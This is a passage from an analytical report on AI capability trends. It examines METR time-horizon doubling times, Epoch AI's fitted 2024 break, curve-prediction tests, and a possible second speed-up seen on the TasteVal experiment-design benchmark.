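|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds (old estimate) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doublings a year, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Doublings a year, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Slope ratio | 1.08 | 1.50 |

The growth rate is nearly steady with the old tasks but increases by half with the new ones. GPT-4's lower score contributes to this increase by flattening the line before GPT-4 and steepening the line after it. METR's fitted doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, so the long-run rate doesn't show the change in shape.

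Part of the new bend may come from combining old and new estimates. Costa compared the seven models for which METR published both, and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that held for the whole range, the revision would mostly have stretched the scale. GPT-2 would have a horizon of about half a second on the new scale, and the slope ratio would be only about 1.1. But none of the 73 new tasks came from the set of very short tasks, so remeasuring GPT-2 might have changed little. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how much of the bend comes from combining the estimates.

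*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, treats the revised figures as confirmation that progress sped up in 2024. That reading has some support, since METR considers the new suite an improvement and found a faster recent trend with it. But the new figures improve on the earlier evidence without being independent of it, because 155 of the 228 tasks come from the old suite, 53 of them with revised definitions or times, and the models largely overlap too.

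### How the March correction affected recent models

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all of the curves slightly too shallow. A shallower curve raises the time horizon of strong models, which succeed at most of the tasks, because it falls to 50% at a longer task length. It tends to lower the horizon of weak models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

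A 20% cut removes 0.32 doublings, whatever the size of the horizon. Its effect on the slope depends on how long ago the break was. In an invented example, the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a slope ratio of 1.75, and the correction then cuts only the latest model by 20%. Drawing a line from the break date to that model gives these corrected ratios:

| Time since the break | Slope ratio before the correction | Slope ratio after it |
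|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| 1 year | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| 2 years | 1.75 | 1.66 |

The correction therefore matters more for a speed-up in late 2025 than for one in 2024. Even cutting GPT-5's measured value by a full 20% would lower the ratio in the previous table only from 1.50 to 1.42.

Other reasonable choices of method also change the estimates for the newest models most. METR found that alternative success curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks usually changes a model's horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop comes from five research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

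Errors in the task lengths probably push in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the true length, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths are overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although that estimate is very uncertain. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 would hardly change. Analysts who ignore these errors can therefore find a recent speed-up that comes partly from overestimated lengths among the longest tasks.

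These problems get worse as models become too capable for the tasks to measure them well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, still supports that paper's core results but warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

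### How many independent records there are

Costa's comparison of METR's two suites is part of a wider audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute and capability, but found too few models with data on both. Only seven of the 62 models in his record have both a METR time horizon and an estimate of their training compute. The record also includes 12 benchmark versions, 27 sources and 144 dated events, such as model releases, benchmark results and corrections.

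Costa then checked where the measurements came from. Of the 71 events that report a substantive number, 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. He measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the events and adding the squares, which gave 0.542. Dividing 1 by this total gives the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources, although 16 contributed.

Costa concludes that the 52 METR results are not 52 independent confirmations, because they share tasks, scoring and a fitting method. A shared error that grows with a model's ability can bend the whole series, and adding more models measured the same way will not remove it.

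The share of METR results is partly due to how Costa built his sample, because he chose models for an analysis that used METR's horizons as its main measure of capability. He does not claim that the sample represents all AI evaluations. His estimate of how the two METR suites relate is also uncertain, because he treats the old scores as exact and uses only seven models. He calculates that such a comparison would need about 31 shared models to have a good chance of detecting a 10% stretch in the scale.

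## The 2024 speed-up in records that pool all developers

Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speed-up in 2024 when they first published the time horizon, but they based this on only a few models. METR and Epoch AI have since examined it with more models and stricter methods. All of these analyses combine models from every developer into a single series.

### An early sign in METR's data

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a long-run doubling time of 212 days. Two recent models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the trend line, which suggested faster growth since 2024. Kwa and colleagues said, however, that the gap was hard to distinguish from noise.

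The researchers had already seen that a short record can give an unstable estimate of the trend. Early in the project they measured only models from 2023 onwards, on tasks of a minute or longer. The time horizon doubled about every six months in that record, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. They decided that any forecast from this record would be unreliable, so they wrote a set of very short tasks to extend it back to GPT-2.

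The first version of the paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models, and a later version gives 143 days. The later version also includes o3, which lay so far above the long-run trend that chance alone would rarely produce the gap (p = 0.006). A faster trend could explain that result, but so could one unusually strong model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) still described the speed-up to a four-month doubling time only as a possibility.

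Kwa and colleagues suggested that the speed-up may have come from developers beginning to use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out many steps towards a goal. Among the failed attempts they compared, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 cases, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. They thought such training would more likely than not raise the growth rate, but that it could also produce a one-time gain from easy improvements.

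Models released after the paper provide a fairer test, because the idea was not based on their results. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the time horizon rose from 56 to 289 minutes on METR's old tasks and from 60 to 320 on its new ones. Both increases imply a doubling time of just under four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the old trend, so a low starting point does not explain the faster pace. Opus 4.5's horizon is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% interval on the new tasks, 170 minutes, implies a doubling time of 182 days, still shorter than 212. This is only one pair of models, but it is better evidence of a lasting change than the six models that Kwa and colleagues had for 2024 and early 2025.

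### Doubling times from three start dates

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives doubling times for three periods, all ending in late 2025. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR reports them.

| Models since | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Doublings a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 2.8 |
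| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 4.1 |

On both sets of tasks, the doubling times shorten as the start date gets later, so the record bends upwards. If the time horizon had grown at a steady rate, all three rows would be about the same, apart from noise. These figures cannot show whether the bend was sudden or gradual, or whether it includes a jump in level.

The rows are also not independent evidence, because all three include the models since 2024 and would share any error in their scores. The long-run figure of 196.5 already includes the faster period, so dividing it by 88.6 does not give the slope ratio. Among earlier models only, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.6 minutes for GPT-4's November 2023 version, doubling about every 256 days. Growth since 2024 is 2.9 times as fast as this earlier pace, compared with 2.2 times the long-run pace, although METR measured GPT-2 only on the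 old tasks.

The result also depends heavily on which model comes first in the period. The next table compares lines from each of four starting models to Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's new tasks.

| First model | First released | Time horizon | Doubling time up to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 151 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days |
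| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 158 days |

The horizon hardly rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a trend line fitted from 2024 starts at the end of a flat stretch and is particularly steep. Starting later gives a longer doubling time, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were strong models for their dates. Forecasters who use 89 days as the current doubling time therefore probably overestimate the pace of growth, even if it is faster than before 2024.

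METR gives no interval for the period since 2024. Its intervals for the other periods come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they do not account for the choice of models. That choice matters because the trend on the new tasks uses only 11 frontier models. METR also warns on its results page that its measurements are not a complete record of the most capable models.

Another concern is that METR has timed people on few of its longest tasks. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) relays a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The horizon doubled six times in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, whereas the long-run pace implies 2.8 doublings. By a rough calculation, such an error would explain the whole difference only if METR had overestimated Opus 4.5's horizon about ninefold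 relative to GPT-4o's.

That is much larger than METR's estimates of the error. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) finds that limiting all task lengths to eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. METR cannot rule out that random errors in task lengths inflate the newest horizons enough to justify a 60% cut. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 60% lower, the doubling time since GPT-4o would be 120 days instead of 93. Errors in task lengths could therefore explain part of the speed-up in METR's data, but probably not most of it.

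### A fitted break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate when the change happened. Its data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two line segments joined at a break date, trying 5,000 possible dates and keeping the one with the smallest squared error.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
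| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line scores better than a single straight line, with a BIC of 47.0 compared with 50.4, even when the break date is counted as an extra parameter. According to Epoch AI, this makes the bend 5.7 times as likely as the straight line if both were equally plausible beforehand. The BIC values also imply an F statistic of about 10. Because Epoch AI searched for the break date, the 5% threshold is between 8.7 and 9.7, so the result passes only narrowly. That threshold is a rough guide for a series of 17 models.

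Epoch AI also resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, leaving out some models and counting others more than once. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. The resampling doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which would require samples from a straight trend.

The slope before the break is much less certain than the slope after it. Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the break, and four of those six predate 2023. Epoch AI advises caution with ECI scores from before 2023, when models were tested on few of the index's benchmarks. The 90% intervals of those four models are 18 to 33 points wide, while the frontier rose only 50 points over the full four years.

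Leaving out the earliest models and refitting Epoch AI's scores, with the break kept at 8 April 2024, gives these results:

| First model in the record | Frontier models | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Leaving out the uncertain early scores hardly changes the slope after the break, but it cuts the slope before the break by two thirds. Including those scores therefore makes the speed-up look smaller. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models. This table also shows a speed-up without them, but a much larger one.

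The shortest record starts with GPT-4, whose March 2023 score may be too high. Using the lower score of GPT-4's June version in the last row raises the slope before the break to 6.4 points a year and reduces the ratio to 2.5. A single score can change the ratio by more than a factor of two. The data support a pace of about 15 or 16 points a year after the break much better than they support any particular ratio to the earlier pace.

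Epoch AI fitted the same kind of line to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both records therefore show growth speeding up during 2024, but the estimated size and date of the change differ. The 90% interval for the ECI's break date ends in August, before the October break in METR's time horizons.

### Why the break seems to precede reasoning models

The usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's estimated break in the ECI.

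An independent analyst found the same puzzle in METR's data. He fitted two joined line segments to the logarithm of the frontier models' time horizons, and BIC again favoured a break. He then repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median break date was in late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. Several models without reasoning training already appeared to be on the faster trend.

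These dates are less certain than they look, because leaving out a fifth of the models shows how much the result depends on particular models but does not account for errors that all the scores share. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data put the break about six months later than this fit did. Even so, Epoch AI's interval for the ECI also ends before September, so bad luck with a few models does not explain the early date well.

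The joined line itself offers another explanation. Suppose that at time T a series jumps by J points and its slope also rises by c points a year. After T, the series is above its old trend by

$$J + c\,(t-T)$$

A joined line has no way to jump, so it has to start the new slope earlier to reach the higher scores. Extending the new line backwards, it meets the old trend where this expression is zero, which is at

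$$t = T - \frac{J}{c}$$

With a slope change of 7 points a year, a jump of 3 points makes the meeting point earlier by 3/7 of a year, or about five months, which is the gap between April and September. If models from the months in between stay on the old trend, they pull the fitted date towards September, so the jump would have to be somewhat larger to give an April date.

The ECI scores from those months partly support this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, from April and May 2024, score 2.2 and 2.6 points below Epoch AI's fitted line, as expected if the faster growth had not yet begun. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out soon after GPT-4o and scores 1 point above the line, which fits the explanation less well.

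In METR's data, some of the progress seems to have come before September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a horizon of 19 minutes on the old tasks, more than twice that of any 2023 model. An updated version reached 30 minutes in October, ahead of o1-preview's 22, although it was not a reasoning model. Anthropic may have been using reinforcement learning to improve its models at coding before it trained any of them to write out long chains of reasoning. That would fit the cause that Kwa and colleagues suggested, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

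### Comparing curves by their predictions

Epoch AI had compared the joined line only with a straight line, and a joined line fits only one kind of change. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves by how well each predicted AI models not yet used to fit it.

The test used four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added so that the record began in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the new tasks. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions, using the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI. The questions came from school and competition mathematics and from FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

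For each measure, Epoch AI prepared the data as a frontier series, as a list of named releases, as the best score on each day, and as daily values interpolated between records. It then fitted these curves:

| Curve | How scores grow |
|---|---|
| Global linear | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Along separate straight lines for reasoning and other models |
| Piecewise linear | At a constant rate that changes once, if BIC favours a change |
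| Log-augmented linear | At a rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | At a rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | At a rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | At a rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Ever faster, becoming infinite at a finite date |

The list gives smooth acceleration a fair chance against a sudden break, which the December analysis did not.

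The test works by hiding the later part of the record. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models up to a certain date and predicted the scores of later ones. It then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process until it reached the end of the record. For each prediction it squared the error. The square root of the average gives a typical error in points:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}$$

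Here ŷ is the predicted score, y is the actual score, and n is the number of predictions. Extra parameters can always improve the fit to past data, but they do not automatically improve predictions, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually predicts badly.

We can roughly reproduce one round of this test with Epoch AI's December 2025 scores. Suppose an analyst knows the scores of the frontier models from GPT-3.5 to o1 (December 2024) and predicts the scores of the three models that set records in the next six months. The table adds a curve that Epoch AI did not test, in which reasoning models score higher than other models but improve at the same rate.

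| | Actual score | One straight line | Jump only | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | 144.0 | 138.3 | 141.4 | 149.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 146.8 | 138.4 | 141.5 | 149.6 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 148.8 | 139.4 | 142.2 | 152.9 |
| Typical error | | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The separate lines roughly halve the error of the single line. Most of the improvement comes from the jump. The slope for reasoning models is too steep because it is based on only two scores, those of o1-mini and o1. At the end of 2024, an analyst could have been fairly confident that reasoning models had raised the level, but not that they had raised the growth rate.

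Later models make a pure jump much less plausible. The frontier rose by 17.6 points in the 14 months from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, it would have risen by about 10. A one-time jump in September 2024 cannot explain the difference, because o1-mini's score already includes it.

Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose errors over the next six months as its main criterion. It also checked errors on the next model alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months. For the frontier series and the named releases, it averaged errors both by release and by day, so that a month with many releases would not dominate the result.

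Epoch AI tested how secure each winner was by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best curves. In a series of 20 models, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial. The group shows which curves came close to winning, but it is not a confidence interval, and Epoch AI calls the method approximate.

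On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's later data, the ECI frontier rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test gives strong evidence of faster growth but does not show whether it began suddenly or gradually. Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

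### How far the prediction test goes

The test is a good check on whether the pace of releases explains the speed-up. If developers had only set records more often, the speed-up should have weakened in the interpolated daily data, but the main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. However, interpolation does not correct for the number of competing models.

The test also compares curve shapes more fairly than a search for the best break date does. But the reasoning split still benefits from hindsight, because hiding the later scores keeps them from affecting the fitted slopes but not the choice of curve. For the ECI, the earliest predictions use data only up to June 2024, when a forecaster would have had no reason to plan a separate line for reasoning models.

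The split between reasoning models and others also does not identify the cause of the speed-up. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and models spent more computing power on each answer and began to write out their reasoning. The split cannot show how much each of these changes contributed. It may also misclassify some models, since a developer could have adopted some of the new methods without releasing a reasoning model.

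None of the eight curves includes a term for the developer. Even the list of named releases puts three companies on one trend, so a change in which companies set records could steepen the curve even if no single company sped up. The mix did change around the break, and OpenAI made eight of the eleven frontier models that followed it in Epoch AI's December record. The prediction test is therefore stronger evidence of a speed-up in the best available model than of one at the typical developer.

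WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures on which Epoch AI found no sign of a speed-up. A single straight line predicted its scores best. This could be a real difference between kinds of task. On WeirdML V2, models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

It could also be due to a lack of data. The record has only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which makes the earlier slope hard to estimate. For example, if six models come out at regular intervals over a year and scatter around their trend by 3 points, the standard error of the slope is 3.6 points a year. That is about half of the speed-up in the ECI, before counting any uncertainty in the later slope. Epoch AI's first WeirdML prediction also uses data up to January 2025, so every curve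 it fitted already included reasoning models. The result is weak evidence against a general speed-up, but it shows that the evidence for one comes from particular kinds of task.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked to improve models at both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

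Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier tasks. But a computer scored all of these tasks, and none had more than 8 of the 16 features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The comparison also covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether progress on the messier tasks sped up in 2024.

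## Whether the pooled record shows a second break after late 2025

The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 does not settle whether the pace rose again in late 2025. Three measurements of public models now extend well into 2026: Epoch AI's frontier series, a new benchmark of how well models design experiments, and METR's revised time horizon. Only the experimental design benchmark shows a clear break, and the apparent size of that break depends heavily on the scale used.

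### Epoch AI's frontier since September 2024

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the ECI frontier had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models two years earlier. It reported a rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These rates describe two classes of model whose records overlap, so they are not rates for the periods before and after a break. The non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and five of its ten models came out after o1-mini, the first model in the reasoning series.

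The non-reasoning series' average of 6 also combines a slow year with a fast one. Its frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Models without reasoning training were therefore already improving quickly in 2024, and much of the gap between 6 and 14 comes from the dates the two series cover rather than the class of model. The non-reasoning series stops after February 2025. The leading developers had by then moved their main effort to reasoning models, so nobody can tell how fast non-reasoning models would have improved with the same money and staff.

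Any test for a second break has to use the reasoning series alone. The series has 13 models, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a single straight line fits their scores to within about 1 point on average. Fitting separate lines before and after 11 December 2025, the date at which the experiment benchmark breaks, gives slopes of 12.6 and 16.7 points a year. The F statistic for this split is 1.9, but with so few models it would have to exceed 4.3 to count as evidence of a break, even for a date fixed in advance.

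A search of every date with at least three models on each side finds no statistically significant second break in the pooled record. The largest F is 3.8, on 7 October 2025, where the slope rises from 14 to 18 points a year. METR dates the speed-up at Anthropic to the same month, but an F of 3.8 is below the threshold even for a date fixed in advance, and the threshold for a searched date is higher.

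The pace may still have changed. With the break dated to December, the slope rises by 4 points a year, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 11 even if all the errors are independent. That range includes both no change and an increase of almost 90%. A full doubling looks unlikely, at least up to June 2026, because the frontier rose by 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, and twice the usual pace would have added nearly 14.

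OpenAI made ten of the 13 models in the series, Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic made one, so faster progress at a developer that was still catching up could have gone unnoticed for months.

New editions of the index can move these figures a little and shift the slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one change to the index, the switch to a Bayesian fit. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dated the earlier break to April 2024, the frontier gained 17.6 points between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. In the September 2026 scores, that gain is 16.4 points, which lowers the pace over those 14 months from 14.9 to 13.9 points a year. That 1-point reduction is a quarter of the size of the 4-point rise after December, so the next edition could strengthen the hint of a second break or remove it.

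### What TasteVal measures

The clear break appears in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, which is roughly the judgement to pick good problems, design good experiments and read the results correctly. *TasteVal* measures only the experimental part, by giving each model a fixed machine-learning problem and testing how well it chooses experiments. One example task, not included in the benchmark itself, is to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages.

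The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does all the coding, runs the experiment and reports the result, so newer models gain nothing from being better programmers. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human researchers, at least two for each of the eight tasks, to work with the same coding agent and budget. They used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline.

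Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing hours the expert needed}}{\text{computing hours the model needed}}$$

Both numbers refer to the same score, which is the final score of the weaker attempt, since two attempts rarely tie. If a model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 0.25. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score as the expert in half the time on the same chip.

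This ratio stops distinguishing between models when the opponent is much stronger or much weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5, whichever is closest to it in date, and then convert all the results to human units. Under their rule, the reference changes around December 2024 and June 2026. A faulty conversion could bend the trend at those dates but would not naturally produce a break in December 2025.

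### A break in December 2025

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and fitted their trend to 17 of them. At every release date that left at least three models on each side, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier and calculated the Chow test's F. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Before that date the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, and from then on every 3.0 months. The slope ratio is 4.7, far above any other estimate of either speed-up. These are some of the scores, including a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares only the final results:

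| Model | Released | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

To account for having searched for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn used a bootstrap that repeats the search on 3,000 artificial series without one. Fewer than one in a thousand of these series produced an F-statistic as large as the one from the real data.

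The correction assumes that one model's error is unrelated to the next one's, which is doubtful for models from the same families on the same eight tasks. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring models' errors would cut F to roughly 9. That would be much less convincing, because a similar search on the performance multiplier gave an F of 7.2 with a p-value of 0.12. Multiplying that 7.2 by the number of parameters, two, gives 14.4, which would pass Andrews's long-series threshold of 11.72, so a bootstrap prevents a false alarm here too.

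The break does not depend on the last one or two models. The fit also lacks the usual warning sign, a drop just before the speed-up, because the new line starts somewhat above the old one. Jaffe and Sherburn refitted the trend in several ways, including measuring every model directly against the experts, joining the two lines and removing models. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months throughout. Dropping the two newest models weakened the result most, but 82% of resamples still showed a break.

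### How the fixed date narrows the interval

Jaffe and Sherburn give two 95% intervals for the doubling time since the break. The interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months when they search for the break date again in each of 1,000 resamples, and 2.3 to 4.8 months when they fix the date at 11 December 2025.

Fixing the break date narrows the interval mostly at the fast end, probably because it excludes the steeper lines that start at GPT-5.4. In the table, the search picked 11 December in 48% of resamples and the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 and came out three months later, so a line that starts there has to climb further in less time. Refitting the published multipliers from GPT-5.4 onwards gives a doubling time of about 2.2 months instead of 3.0. The wider interval is the better one to report because it includes the uncertainty in the date, which the search itself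 chose.

### Which models enter the fit

Jaffe and Sherburn left Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 out of the trend because these models, all from Chinese developers, were not at the frontier when they came out. All three scored less than half of what the new trend line implies for their dates. Including them would lower the later line and add scatter, which would reduce F. The effect on the slope is harder to guess, because Kimi K2.5 came out early in the new period and would make the line steeper, while the other two came out later and would flatten it.

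Because of the exclusion, this trend describes leading models rather than the typical developer's. The selection is still less strict than in a frontier series, which would include only models that set a record on TasteVal. At least four of the 17 models here, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, scored below an earlier model.

The remaining models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic made one of the six models before the break and six of the eleven from then on. Such a shift can change the slope of a pooled trend, but it seems to explain little here. Fitting a trend to the published multipliers for OpenAI's models alone gives a doubling time of about 14 months before the break and three and a half months after it. Without GPT-6 Astra, the later doubling time is about five and a half months, which is still much shorter than before but is based on only four models.

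### Why the final scores show no break

The performance multiplier uses the same attempts by the same models, but a single trend, doubling every 14.6 months, fits it adequately over the whole period. The two measures differ because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose the expert reaches 90% of the final score in the first 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the last 10%. A model that ends at 90% then has a compute multiplier of 0.25, and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a final score one ninth higher corresponds to a compute multiplier four times as large.

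As models approach the expert's level, the same gain in the final result raises the compute multiplier by more, so steady progress in results can look like an acceleration. The real scores follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and o3, the final result roughly doubled and the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, the final result rose by only 44%, but the compute multiplier tripled. This uneven scale probably accounts for a good part of the slope ratio of 4.7.

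Which measure to trust depends on the question. If computing power for experiments is what limits AI research, a model that needs a third as much of it is three times as useful in that respect, and the speed-up matters whatever its cause. The break is much weaker evidence that the models' underlying judgement began to improve faster.

Another test in the same paper suggests steadier progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and unavoidable noise accounts for at least 0.21. One smooth curve fits these predictions fairly well.

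### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

Results from METR's older task suite could not establish whether a second break had occurred, because the best models had nearly saturated the suite by early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up could be real or a statistical artefact.

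On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These include time horizons and a modelled measure called the MCI. METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the ceiling on what the suite can measure, although people can time only a limited number of them.

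According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. That rules out a general slowdown on those tasks but is weak evidence about a second break, because growth could be exponential at either the old rate or a faster one. Telling them apart requires comparing doubling times before and after late 2025.

The results differed on open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show performance at only one point in time, so they are consistent with either a fast or a slow trend.

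### Whether the three records disagree

A further calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn largely reconciles the ECI and TasteVal results for December 2025, which seem to contradict each other. They plotted the compute multiplier against each model's ECI score instead of its release date. If TasteVal had reflected only a general speed-up that the ECI also measured, the points would have followed one line. Instead there was again a break at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it.

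Combining these figures with a steady 14 ECI points a year gives a doubling time of 13.5 months before the break and 3.9 months after it. The direct estimates are 14.0 and 3.0 months, and 3.9 is well inside the interval for the second estimate. So even if the ECI frontier had advanced at a constant pace throughout, TasteVal would still have shown a sharp break. The two records are consistent, but a given improvement counts for a different amount on each scale.

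It is less clear why each ECI point began to correspond to a larger gain in experimental skill. Models may really have improved faster at choosing experiments than at the tasks in the index. The compute scale may also stretch near the expert's level, as the final scores suggest, so that the same improvement in skill produces a larger gain in score. Or the ECI may be compressed at the top, so that a recent point represents more ability than an earlier one. In that case, ability would have accelerated somewhat even though the ECI trend is straight. All three explanations could be partly true.

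Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on TasteVal, while METR's staff found no use for the models' evaluations in its open-ended tasks. These results also seem to disagree about judgement, but TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth solving. It also provides an automatic score after nearly every experiment. The winning methods were not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 official submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature.

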